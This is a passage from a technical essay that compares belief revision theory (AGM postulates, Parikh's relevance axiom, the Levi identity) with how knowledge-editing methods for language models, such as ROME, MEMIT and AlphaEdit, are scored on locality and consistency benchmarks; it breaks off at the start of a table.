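2. Since P(r | p) is also below t, the probability of p and r together is below t².
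3. She didn't believe p → ¬r, which together with r would imply ¬p. So the probability of p and r together is above 1 − t.
4. It follows that 1 − t < t², which requires t to be greater than about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio.

At or below that value, an agent whose beliefs are consistent and closed can follow both AGM and the threshold rule.

This gives defenders of vacuity one reply, but few people would say that a model believes a claim it gives a probability of 0.6. Defenders could also treat AGM as a theory of certainty, as Gärdenfors did. With a threshold of 1, conditioning on any p with a probability above zero satisfies all six postulates. But language models hardly ever give a claim a probability of 1.

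Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory is a more ambitious reply. It requires a belief's probability to stay above a set value if the agent learns anything compatible with her beliefs. In the urn example, the belief "black or a circle" is stable for a value of 0.65, because its probability falls only to 2/3. Leitgeb's agent keeps this belief and concludes that the object is a circle. His revision rule satisfies all the AGM postulates. But the agent now believes something with a probability of 2/3, although her initial beliefs all had a probability of at least 0.9. For this reason, Shear and Fitelson describe AGM as the more risk-seeking policy.

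Goodman and Salow (*Belief Revision from Probability*, 2023) deny that rational beliefs should be this stable. They imagine someone who will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.99, it is reasonable to believe that this will happen within seven flips, since the probability is 127/128. If the first flip lands tails, the chance of heads by the seventh flip falls to 63/64, or about 0.984, and it seems right to give up the belief and expect heads by the eighth flip instead. Giving up the belief violates vacuity, because a first flip of tails was compatible with everything the person believed. They report that if stability is required, the only informative belief anyone can have about the number of flips is that there will be one.

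They use the same coin example to argue against inclusion. Suppose the agent leaves before the first flip and later hears that the coin landed heads within seven flips, as she already believed it would. The probability that it landed heads within six is now 126/127, or about 0.992, so she can come to believe that it did, even though her old beliefs and the news together did not imply this.

This result is compatible with the proof that conditioning respects inclusion, because the proof applies only to agents who believe every sufficiently probable statement, and such agents often violate closure. Before the news, an agent of this kind already believes that the first heads won't come on exactly the seventh flip, a statement with probability 127/128. Combined with the news, this belief implies that there were at most six flips. Goodman and Salow's agent must keep her beliefs closed, so she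 can't hold both that belief and the belief that there were at most seven flips, because together they imply that there were at most six, which has a probability below 0.99. The news then strengthens her evidence enough to rule out the seventh flip.

In another of their examples, whether an agent violates vacuity depends on what the tester asks. The agent holds a deck of cards that is 90 percent likely to be ordinary and 10 percent likely to be a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. Her threshold for belief is 0.85, so she believes the deck is ordinary. She then draws an ace of spades, which makes the trick deck about 85 percent likely, just above the threshold, and she reverses her belief. If the tester asks only whether the deck is ordinary, the draw was compatible with her beliefs, and she has violated vacuity. If the tester also asks whether she will draw the ace of spades, she believed beforehand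 that she would not, so the draw conflicts with her beliefs and vacuity doesn't apply.

Goodman and Salow treat beliefs as always relative to a question. The tester's list of probes would play a similar role for an edited model, so the same edit could be non-conflicting on a short list and conflicting on a longer one. When a model loses a belief q after a non-conflicting edit, a tester can compare its new confidence in q with the unedited model's confidence in q on the supposition that p. If the two are close, the model has violated vacuity by doing what conditional probability recommends. If the unedited model would have remained confident in q supposing p, the edit itself more likely caused the loss.

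## Which postulate, if any, requires locality?

Locality requires answers to unrelated probes to stay the same after an edit. Inclusion and vacuity protect unrelated beliefs when the edit doesn't conflict with existing beliefs, but none of the six AGM postulates protects them when it does, so locality demands more than AGM. Its closest counterpart is an extra axiom that Parikh (1999) proposed in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* to fill this gap.

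### An editor that forgets everything

Parikh starts from a revision rule he calls the trivial update:

K∗p = K+p, if ¬p ∉ K

K∗p = Cn({p}), if ¬p ∈ K

If the new sentence p doesn't conflict with the agent's beliefs, she adds it. If it does, she discards all her old beliefs and keeps only p and its consequences. The result is closed, contains p, is consistent if p is, and doesn't depend on how p is worded. Inclusion and vacuity can't fail when an edit conflicts with existing beliefs. This trivial update satisfies all six basic postulates, and Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) point out in *Full Characterization of Parikh’s Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* that it also satisfies the two supplementary ones.

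Suppose an editor worked this way and changed the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome. The edited model would no longer contain the Louvre's location. It also couldn't infer that the tower is in Italy, because it would have lost the fact that Rome is in Italy. The result would satisfy the AGM postulates, but the editor would fail every locality probe about a fact the model held before the edit.

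AGM also allows an edit to reverse unrelated beliefs. Aravanis and colleagues describe an agent who believes two unrelated sentences, a and b. When she learns that a is false, she concludes that b is false too, and some AGM revision functions give this result. Likewise, an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could also make it place the Louvre there. Fine-tuning GPT-J on CounterFact had roughly this effect.

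### Splitting beliefs by subject matter

Parikh's remedy is to divide an agent's beliefs into unrelated subjects. His examples are his own beliefs about where his children are, the health of his teeth and an election in India. If he learns he is wrong about where his children are, his beliefs about the election should not change.

To make this precise, he starts with the atoms of a language, which are its basic sentences. Suppose the atoms fall into two groups with none in common, and let L₁ and L₂ be the languages built from each group. They split K if there is a sentence a in L₁ and a sentence b in L₂ such that

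K = Cn({a, b})

All the agent's beliefs then follow from one sentence about each subject. For example, let the atoms be P, Q, R and S, and let K consist of "P, and either Q or R" and its consequences. P forms one group, and Q and R form another because the agent believes that at least one of them is true without knowing which. S forms a third group, about which she has no beliefs. Parikh proves that every belief set has exactly one finest splitting, which divides the atoms as far as possible.

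The relevance axiom applies if L₁ and L₂ split K in this way and the new sentence p belongs to L₁. It requires that

K∗p = (Cn({a}) ∗₁ p) + b

where ∗₁ is a revision operation for L₁. In other words, the agent revises her beliefs about the first subject and then adds back everything she believed about the second.

The tower edit can serve as a small example, with three atoms:

- p: The Eiffel Tower is in Rome.
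- x: The Eiffel Tower is in exactly one of the two cities, Paris and Rome.
- l: The Louvre is in Paris.

Before the edit, K = Cn({¬p, x, l}), which implies that the tower is in Paris. Each atom is a separate group in the finest splitting. The edit concerns only p, so the axiom requires replacing ¬p with p and keeping the rest, which gives K∗p = Cn({p, x, l}). This implies that the tower is in Rome and not in Paris, and the belief about the Louvre's location is unchanged. The trivial update would have lost both x and l, so the axiom rules it out.

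The result depends on which sentences count as atoms. Suppose e, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", replaces x as the second atom. The agent's beliefs stay the same, since Cn({¬p, e, l}) = Cn({¬p, x, l}). But the axiom now requires K∗p = Cn({p, e, l}), which puts the tower in both cities. Parikh doesn't discuss such a case, but it follows from his definition. If an agent has an opinion on every atom, the axiom requires it to keep its opinions on all atoms except those in the new sentence. This comes close to the strict definitions of editing that don't allow the tower's country to change along with its city.

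Parikh notes that the choice of atoms is open. If his children Vikram and Uma have gone to a movie together, he may treat "Vikram is home if and only if Uma is home" as an atom. When he learns that Uma is home, he keeps this sentence and concludes that Vikram is home too. The choice of x in the tower example works the same way.

A related difficulty arises if the language breaks sentences into names and relations. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Paris" then share the symbols for "is in" and "Paris", so no splitting can separate them. CounterFact's neighbouring subjects all share a relation and an object with the edited fact, so the axiom protects them only if each whole statement counts as an atom.

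Parikh proved that his axiom is compatible with the six basic postulates, and later work extended this to all eight. Aravanis and colleagues show what the axiom means for the usual ways of constructing a revision, one of which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. In such a ranking, the belief about the Louvre survives the tower edit exactly when the agent would give up "The tower is not in Rome" more readily than "Either the tower is not in Rome or the Louvre is in Paris". The "or" sentence has two independent supports, because either half is enough to make it true. Roughly, the axiom requires the agent to hold more firmly to beliefs with more independent support. The paper gives corresponding conditions for the selection functions that pick the best subsets of K. The axiom therefore narrows the choice that AGM leaves open without requiring a new kind of revision.

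The axiom also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version only requires beliefs about the other subject to stay the same:

(K∗p) ∩ L₂ = K ∩ L₂

The strong version adds that those beliefs must not influence how the agent revises its beliefs about the first subject. Suppose an editor resolves a conflict about the tower differently depending on whether the model places the Louvre in Paris or Lyon. If it leaves the Louvre's location unchanged in both cases, it satisfies the weak version but violates the strong one. Locality scores can't detect this violation because they are computed from a single model before and after an edit, so locality is closest to the weak version.

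### What unchanged answers rule out

Under the equation in the weak version, the agent may neither lose nor gain a belief about the other subject. The unchanged-output formula for locality is similarly strict. If the model could not name the architect of the Louvre's pyramid before the tower edit but names one afterward, the changed answer counts as a failure.

*MuEdit* (2026) still uses accuracy to score locality on zsRE, and CounterFact compares the old and new objects. Neither measure depends on what the model answered before the edit.

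The table applies the three scores to the Louvre, after the tower edit, and to an example from Meng and colleagues. In that example, GPT-2 XL wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, and the edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. For the CounterFact score, the table assumes that the old object remains more probable than the new one unless the new one becomes the model's answer.

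| Subject | Answer before | Answer after | Unchanged output | Accuracy | CounterFact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre | Paris | Paris | pass | pass | pass |
| Louvre | Paris | Rome | fail | fail | fail |
| Louvre | Paris | Lyon | fail | fail | pass |
| Millikan | astronomy | astronomy | pass | fail | pass |
| Millikan | astronomy | physics | fail | pass | pass |

The last two rows show that requiring unchanged output rewards a model for keeping its errors and penalises it for correcting them. Meng and colleagues count it in ROME's favour that the model still described Millikan as an astronomer, whereas it called him a biologist after constrained fine-tuning and a medical scientist after two hypernetwork methods. The relevance axiom also supports keeping the belief, because news about Curie gives the agent no reason to change her mind about Millikan, and AGM doesn't require beliefs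 to be true. Someone who wants a more accurate model may prefer the last row, but accuracy is a different goal from locality.

Even unchanged output doesn't match the axiom exactly, because it tracks the model's top answer rather than its beliefs. If the threshold for belief is a probability of 0.9, a model whose probability for "Paris" drops from 0.95 to 0.4 has lost a belief, but it still passes the probe if "Paris" remains its top answer. A model whose top answer changes fails the probe, even if both answers were below the threshold and no belief was lost or gained.

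### Are the probes really unrelated?

CounterFact's probes come from querying Wikidata for other subjects that have the same relation to the old object. For the Eiffel Tower, these include places in Paris such as the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because the model represents them similarly to the edited subject, so an edit is more likely to affect what the model says about them. The query can establish that the Louvre is in Paris, but not that a given model's beliefs about the Louvre are independent of its beliefs about the tower.

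Parikh illustrates the difference with an agent who believes only that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful. The agent then meets Susan and finds that she isn't beautiful. This shouldn't change the agent's belief about Barbara. But if the agent had also believed that Barbara made her money representing Susan, a beautiful model, the news about Susan could be a reason to doubt that Barbara is rich. "Is Barbara rich?" is a fair locality probe for the first set of beliefs but not for the second.

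The formal definition captures this only with a suitable choice of atoms. "Barbara is rich if and only if Susan is beautiful" already follows from the separate beliefs that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful, so adding it to K changes nothing. The link matters only if the agent treats it as basic, as with Vikram and Uma.

In the same way, a model might treat "The Louvre and the Eiffel Tower are in the same city" as a basic belief. An edit that places the tower in Rome would then lead the model to place the Louvre there too. The new answer about the Louvre counts as a locality failure, although the revision respects the relevance axiom. One check is to ask the unedited model where the Louvre would be if the tower were in Rome. If it answers "Rome", the change after the edit may reflect a belief the model already had rather than damage.

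Probes about other attributes of the edited subject make a similar assumption. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) gives the example of an edit that changes Lionel Messi's profession to basketball player and should leave his nationality unchanged. That is reasonable if the model's belief about his nationality is based on where he was born, but if it is based on his having played football for Argentina, the edit removes the reason for it.

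Even topics that look unrelated can be connected. Hase and colleagues discuss the raven paradox, in which seeing something that is neither black nor a raven can support the claim that all ravens are black. If every raven you have seen is black and only one object in the world remains unseen, learning that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. With billions of objects still unseen, the same apple would be almost no evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on a background belief about the number of objects. In 2024, Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had considered a model's background beliefs when judging its behaviour after an edit.

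Sometimes the dataset itself links an edited fact to a supposedly unedited question. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that require chaining several facts. One edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the USA. Another question, which the dataset treats as unedited, also depends on his citizenship, so its correct answer changes while its label doesn't. With 100 edits, this affected 2,013 of the 3,000 cases in one part of the benchmark and 1,421 of the 1,868 in another. Using the unedited cases as locality probes would therefore have penalised models for drawing correct conclusions. Most earlier studies avoided the problem by testing only the edited cases, but then they couldn't measure locality.

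More distant probes would be less likely to have hidden connections to the edited fact, but they would also make the test less sensitive. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't check distant facts, such as whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. A change there would be clear evidence of damage. CounterFact's neighbours are more sensitive probes, but they are less likely to be independent of the edited fact.

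### Damage that standard probes miss

Some locality failures may be justified changes, but the standard scores also miss much real change. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used each of ten methods to make 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides the standard scores, they measured how often the model's most probable next token after an unrelated question stayed the same. The table gives some of their CounterFact results, in percent. PMET is a locate-then-edit method related to MEMIT.

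| Editor | Efficacy | CounterFact score | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 |

MEMIT lowered the standard score by less than two points, although the top token changed on nearly a quarter of the probes. WISE and PMET have almost the same standard score, but PMET changed almost four in ten top tokens, while WISE changed almost none. Preserving them was easier for WISE because most of its edits failed. On zsRE, where the standard score is the share of correct tokens, PMET raised the score from 38.6 to 47.8 percent but kept only 13.1 percent of the top tokens.

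One reason is that the reference answers often differ from what the model believed before editing. Liu and colleagues asked the unedited model 2,000 locality questions from each dataset and had a second language model compare its answers with the reference answers. The answers matched in only about 33 percent of cases on zsRE and 51 percent on CounterFact. In the other cases, the model had no belief matching the reference answer for an edit to damage. But on these mismatched questions, the unedited model passed CounterFact's comparison 81.2 percent of the time and got 37.6 percent of the tokens right on zsRE. This is partly because some answers are easy to complete. After "Massachusetts", for example, a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

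MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge. Changing it from the weakest to the strongest protection raised the share of unchanged top tokens on CounterFact from 74.1 to 95.4 percent, but raised the standard score only from 87.1 to 89.7. The standard score is therefore a poor guide to how much an editor disturbs other knowledge.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the new measure is also limited, because it checks only one token position. A model that now begins its answer with "The" instead of "Paris" counts as changed even if it still goes on to name Paris. The figures show that the standard scores miss changes in behaviour, but not how many of those changes are lost or gained beliefs. The group's other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares all the next-token probabilities before and after the edit, so it also registers shifts too small to affect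 any belief. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) already reports both measures alongside the usual score.

Comparing outputs before and after an edit doesn't help if the probes or the comparison are too coarse. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, first used the unchanged-output formula from a popular software library and got identical scores for every method. General exams can also be too coarse. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), most edited models performed much like the original on locality questions built from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while questions written to test locality showed clearer differences.

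The context of a probe also matters. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) puts the edited statement before CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". An AGM agent who has already accepted p learns nothing from hearing it again, so her answer about the Louvre shouldn't change. *Editing Large Language Models* found that editors did well on other attributes of the edited subject but generally poorly on this kind of prompt. Such a sentence may also distract an unedited model, so a fair test would compare the edited and unedited models on the same prompt.

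The side effects of an edit don't follow the boundaries between subject matters. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compared the gradients of pairs of facts, which show how the model's weights would have to change to make each fact more likely. The more similar the gradients, the more an edit to one fact affected the other, with a correlation of up to 0.85. This held even for some facts that were logically unrelated or contradicted each other. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits disturbed unrelated prompts more when the prompts shared words with the edit. Similar gradients and shared words don't make two facts relevant to each other in Parikh's sense. If an edit changes a fact that is close to it only in these ways, that is therefore good evidence that the relevance axiom has failed.

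Damage can also build up over a series of edits. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of each edit by comparison with the model just before it. By that standard, 100 edits could each score 99 percent on locality and together change every original answer, if each edit changed a different one percent. In the paper's experiments on GPT-2 XL, a long series of ROME edits increased the sum of the absolute values in the edited weight matrix by 317 percent, compared with 61 percent for MEMIT. The paper links this drift to a decline in general abilities such as summarising text and answering questions.

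## Would the standard metrics notice a contradiction in an edited model?

The consistency postulate requires K∗p to be free of contradictions whenever p is. None of the four standard metrics tests this. An edited model can get a perfect score on all four and still contradict itself, because each metric compares one answer at a time with a target, and a contradiction usually arises between two or more answers.

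### How a perfect score can hide a contradiction

Suppose an edit was meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the edited model gives these answers:

| Prompt | Answer | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Rome | efficacy |
| The location of the Eiffel Tower is | Rome | paraphrase score |
| The Louvre is in | Paris | locality |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | portability |
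| Is it true that the Eiffel Tower is not in Rome? | yes | – |
| Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris? | yes | – |
| Is the Eiffel Tower on the Champ de Mars? | yes | – |
| Is everything on the Champ de Mars in Paris? | yes | – |

The model scores 100 percent on every metric, but it affirms both that the tower is in Rome and that it isn't. It also affirms that the tower is in Paris, which contradicts the Rome answer if the model still affirms that no building is in two cities. The two answers about the Champ de Mars also imply the old location. A locality test could count those two answers as successes, since the edit left them unchanged.

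Completion prompts can't reveal a contradiction, because a model has only one top answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in". Portability comes closer, since it can detect that a model still places the tower in France after an edit moved it to another country. But "France" and "I don't know" count equally as failures, although only "France" contradicts the new fact.

CounterFact's "consistency" score, which measures text similarity, doesn't help detect contradictions either. *CoME* (Jung, Seo et al., 2025) describes it as comparing word frequencies, with more weight given to words that are rare elsewhere. "The tower is in Rome" and "The tower is not in Rome" differ only by "not", a very common word, so they would get nearly the same score.

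### Counting contradictions

Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence. A model with one contradiction about the Eiffel Tower therefore has the same belief set as a model with contradictions on every topic. Models contain contradictions even before an edit, so nearly all of them would fail a pass-or-fail test for consistency.

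A useful score has to start from the answers the model actually gave and count the conflicts among them. One way is to list the smallest groups of accepted statements that can't all be true. The example above has three such groups:

- The tower is in Rome; the tower is not in Rome.
- The tower is in Rome; the tower is in Paris; no building is in two cities.
- The tower is in Rome; the tower is on the Champ de Mars; everything on the Champ de Mars is in Paris; no building is in two cities.

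All three groups contain the edited fact, which suggests that the edit caused the contradictions. A contradiction about the height of Mount Everest would form a group without the edited fact, and would probably have existed before the edit.

A tester can therefore count the groups before and after the edit and attribute only the new ones to the edit. This is more lenient than AGM, whose consistency postulate says that revising K by any consistent p must give a consistent result, even if K was inconsistent. An AGM agent with contradictory beliefs about Mount Everest would lose the contradiction on learning that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but nobody expects an editing method to do this.

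### Asking in the negative

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested how nine recent locate-then-edit methods handle negation. One of their examples changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They edited models with either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". They then had the models complete the sentence both with and without "not".

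The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edit's target, here "English", after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits. Figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 73.2 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 |

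If the two CounterFact figures for ordinary edits, 95.6 and 73.1, are both right, the model both asserted and denied the new fact in about two thirds of cases or more.

If an AGM agent has consistent beliefs, and one of them is that Darrieux's only native language is French, it already believes that English is not her native language. Being told so in a negative edit would therefore change none of its beliefs. But after negative edits on CounterFact, the model gave the denied answer 83 percent of the time.

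Liu and colleagues suspect that these methods tie the subject to the target word and largely ignore the words in between. On Wiki-Counterfact, none of the nine methods led Llama-3 to give the target for more than 8.2 percent of the "is not" prompts, so their description of the methods as failing completely on all four datasets is too strong. The test also needs a baseline, since an unedited model might complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" simply because the word is closely associated with her.

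The researchers also asked edited models to judge whether the new statement was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer to 93.4 percent of the CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3 percent of the statements correctly. The correct judgement was always "true", so a model that tends to say "false" would score badly whatever it believed. These results are contradictions only if the tester counts both completions and judgements as beliefs. If only judgements count, they are violations of the success postulate.

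### Old answers that come back

Other contradictions appear only when the context changes. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a short text mentioning the old answer before the edit prompt. The text was a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question about the old fact. For an edit that replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president, the question was "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

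The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct went back to the old answer. Without the added text, all three editors had an efficacy of 100 percent on these facts.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

The researchers kept only test cases in which ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already produced the old answer, so these are not general failure rates. They did not use AlphaEdit to select the cases, so AlphaEdit's results show that the problem carries over from one editor to another.

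Neither a repeated name nor a question asserts anything, so an AGM agent would have no reason to give up the new fact. The summaries are less clear-cut, because a summary of Joe Biden's life probably says that he was president, which could count as evidence against the edit. The model also gives only one answer in any one context. The contradiction appears when a tester combines answers from several contexts, which assumes that they all express the beliefs of the same agent.

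Xie and colleagues traced the reversals partly to attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in the model's later layers. Some of these heads carried the old answer to the position where the model predicts the next word. The edits seem to have made the new answer available without removing the old one.

### Facts that still lead to the old answer

An edited model may never state the old fact but still retain the facts needed to deduce it. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tests for this. In its main example, an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. If the model retains the facts that Harry is in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts, it can still deduce his old school.

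To find such chains, they ask the unedited model questions and have it reason step by step. They extract individual facts from its reasoning, have people check and add to them, and connect the facts in a graph. Each path from Harry Potter to Hogwarts becomes a series of up to five questions, one for each link. Their dataset, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains, 100 of them about Harry Potter.

After an AlphaEdit edit to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, efficacy was 100 percent, but 80 of the 100 Harry Potter chains still led to Hogwarts. The paper measures how much of each chain survives with a score called Indirect Fact Recovery (IFR):

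IFR = Σᵢ (R′ᵢ / Rᵢ) / √nᵢ ÷ Σᵢ 1/√nᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the product of the probabilities of the original answers along chain i before the edit, R′ᵢ is the same product after the edit, and nᵢ is the number of steps. If the model was certain of both steps in a two-step chain and gives each a probability of 0.8 after the edit, the chain's ratio is 0.64. Dividing by √nᵢ gives shorter chains more weight. In the Harry Potter case, IFR was 0.814 for two-step chains and 0.402 for five-step chains.

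The table compares five editors on the whole dataset, again with Llama-3-8B. Preservation measures how well the model keeps related facts about other subjects, such as the connection between Gryffindor and Hogwarts.

| Editor | Efficacy | IFR (lower is better) | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.792 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| RECT | 0.708 | 0.487 | 0.823 |
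| PRUNE | 0.875 | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.685 |

ROME has the best IFR and the worst preservation. It breaks many chains, apparently by damaging facts that the edit gave no reason to change. The trivial update, which discards every old belief in a conflict, would have a perfect IFR because no old beliefs would be left to reason from. A better editor would make the model give up the belief that Harry is in Gryffindor and keep the belief that Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts. Giving up either belief would break the chain and satisfy the consistency postulate.

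IFR also counts some chains that involve no contradiction. Baser and colleagues keep a chain if it plausibly implies the old fact, which is a weaker condition than logical consequence. For example, Minerva McGonagall teaches Harry Transfiguration, and she works at Hogwarts. That strongly suggests that he went to school there, but she could have taught him somewhere else. To measure consistency, a tester would have to keep only the chains whose links, together with rules the model accepts, logically imply the old fact.

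### Edits that conflict with each other

Two successful edits can also contradict each other. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a second edit changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. If each person has only one spouse, making the second edit requires undoing the first.

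They measured how much the second edit lowered the probability of the fact that the first edit introduced. For comparison, they also edited the same relation twice in the same direction, for example by changing Marie's husband twice. The table gives the average reduction for GPT-J, in percent.

| Editor | Same direction | Reversed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| MEND | 82.4 | 60.7 |
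| ROME | 94.3 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 88.9 | −1.2 |

ROME and MEMIT replaced the earlier fact when the second edit used the same relation, but barely changed it when the second edit reversed the relation. The edited models are old, but the cause is probably the same weakness with reversed relations that Xu and colleagues found in Llama-3 and Qwen-3. An editor that doesn't connect the two directions can't detect the conflict.

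A second test links two edits through a fact that neither changes. The first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* to French, and the next changes the language Shakespeare wrote in to German. Because *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's, the benchmark requires the model to conclude that it was written in German. Any drop in the model's confidence that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* counts as damage.

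AGM is more permissive here. If the model believes that an author's works are all in one language, it can restore consistency by giving up the claim that *Hamlet* is in French, Shakespeare's authorship or the rule about languages. A drop in its confidence about the authorship could therefore be damage or a legitimate way to resolve the conflict. With ROME on GPT-J, the probability of the linking fact fell by 81 percent on average. Li and colleagues don't report whether the models that lost it were also the ones that avoided the contradiction.

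One response is to look for conflicts before editing. *OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that checks each new fact against a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, for both an old object and a conflicting reversed relation. These checks can keep the graph consistent, but they don't guarantee that the model's answers are consistent.

### Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

A score based on probabilities can show how much two answers disagree, whereas classical logic only classes them as consistent or inconsistent. Hase and colleagues (2024) built an artificial world in which they could calculate what a model should believe after an edit.

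They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some properties depend on others, so that where people studied affected their likely occupation. From these facts they generated a training text of 204 million tokens. It included some false statements, sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and statements labelled true or false. They trained a small language model (83 million parameters) on this text alone and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data.

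The Bayesian model calculates the probability of an occupation by considering each school the person might have attended:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose an edit raises the probability that Arthur Green went to a certain architecture school to 0.95. If 70 percent of its students become architects, compared with 10 percent of people from elsewhere, the probability that he is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

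Hase and colleagues then edited the language model with a form of LoRA and compared its probabilities with the Bayesian ones on 5,000 test cases. The edited model always gave the new answer to the edit prompt. But on questions about a dependent property, such as the occupation, where the edit should have changed the most likely answer, its accuracy fell from 97 percent before the edit to 1 percent after it. The average error in its probabilities rose from 0.34 to 0.59, while answers about other subjects hardly changed.

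This failure doesn't violate the consistency postulate, because someone can go to architecture school and become a film producer. The Bayesian standard requires more than AGM here, since the model must also update its beliefs about things the new fact makes likely but doesn't prove.

The researchers' other checks come closer to testing consistency. Each compares two probabilities that should match, and the table gives the average difference between them. A and B are statements, and P(A) is the probability that the model labels A true.

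| What should match | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of completing a statement with the object, and of calling the full statement true | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| P(A) and 1 − P(not A) | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| P(A and B) and P(A) × P(B) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| P(A or B) and P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Editing clearly worsened only the match between completions and true-or-false judgements. The effect was larger when the edit corrected a model's mistake, with the difference growing from 0.33 to 0.54. This agrees with the true-or-false results of Liu and colleagues, where models gave the new answer but often did not call it true. The negation error was present before the edit and hardly changed, so a tester who had not measured it beforehand might have blamed the editor for all of it.

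The negation check is less strict than it looks, because a model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 passes it perfectly. The checks for "and" and "or" are too strict, because their equations hold only if A and B are independent. Probability theory requires only that P(A and B) lie between P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of P(A) and P(B). The researchers paired each edited statement with an arbitrary one, which makes independence plausible but doesn't guarantee it. They note that their model doesn't seem to have learned what the connectives mean, and that a larger model might do better.

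### Removing the old belief before adding the new one

AGM's standard construction of revision prevents contradictions by removing ¬p before it adds p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula, known as the Levi identity:

K∗p = (K÷¬p) + p

Here K÷¬p is the contraction of K by ¬p. If p is consistent, the contracted set doesn't imply ¬p, so adding p leaves it consistent. If K implies ¬p and the agent added p before contracting, she would be committed to every sentence and could no longer distinguish her old beliefs from the rest.

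Many editors have no separate step for removing the old belief. They make the new answer more likely, which may not suppress the old one. F-Learning, a 2024 method by Ni and colleagues, follows the order of the Levi identity by training a model to forget the old fact before it learns the new one. CoME, by Jung and colleagues, combines the two steps in one edit.

CoME works on top of a locate-then-edit method such as MEMIT or PMET. These methods compute a vector δ that makes the model produce the new answer when added to its internal state h. CoME also computes a vector δ′ that would make it produce the old answer. Both vectors presumably contain information about how to phrase an answer, so CoME estimates the part of δ′ that they share, δ″, and leaves that part alone. The new target state is

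z′ = h + δ − α(δ′ − δ″)

where α controls the strength of the unlearning and is normally 0.1. To limit side effects, CoME applies the subtraction only to the 20 percent of components where it would be largest.

This resembles the Levi identity, but contraction removes "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome", and the selection function determines whether the tower's old location or the rule about buildings and cities is removed too. CoME instead fixes that choice in advance by targeting the old location. It doesn't look for other beliefs that imply that location, so the model could still infer from facts about the Champ de Mars that the tower is in Paris. Contraction would also have to stop those facts from implying that the tower is not in Rome.

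The table shows the effect of adding CoME after 10,000 CounterFact edits, in percent.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Locality |
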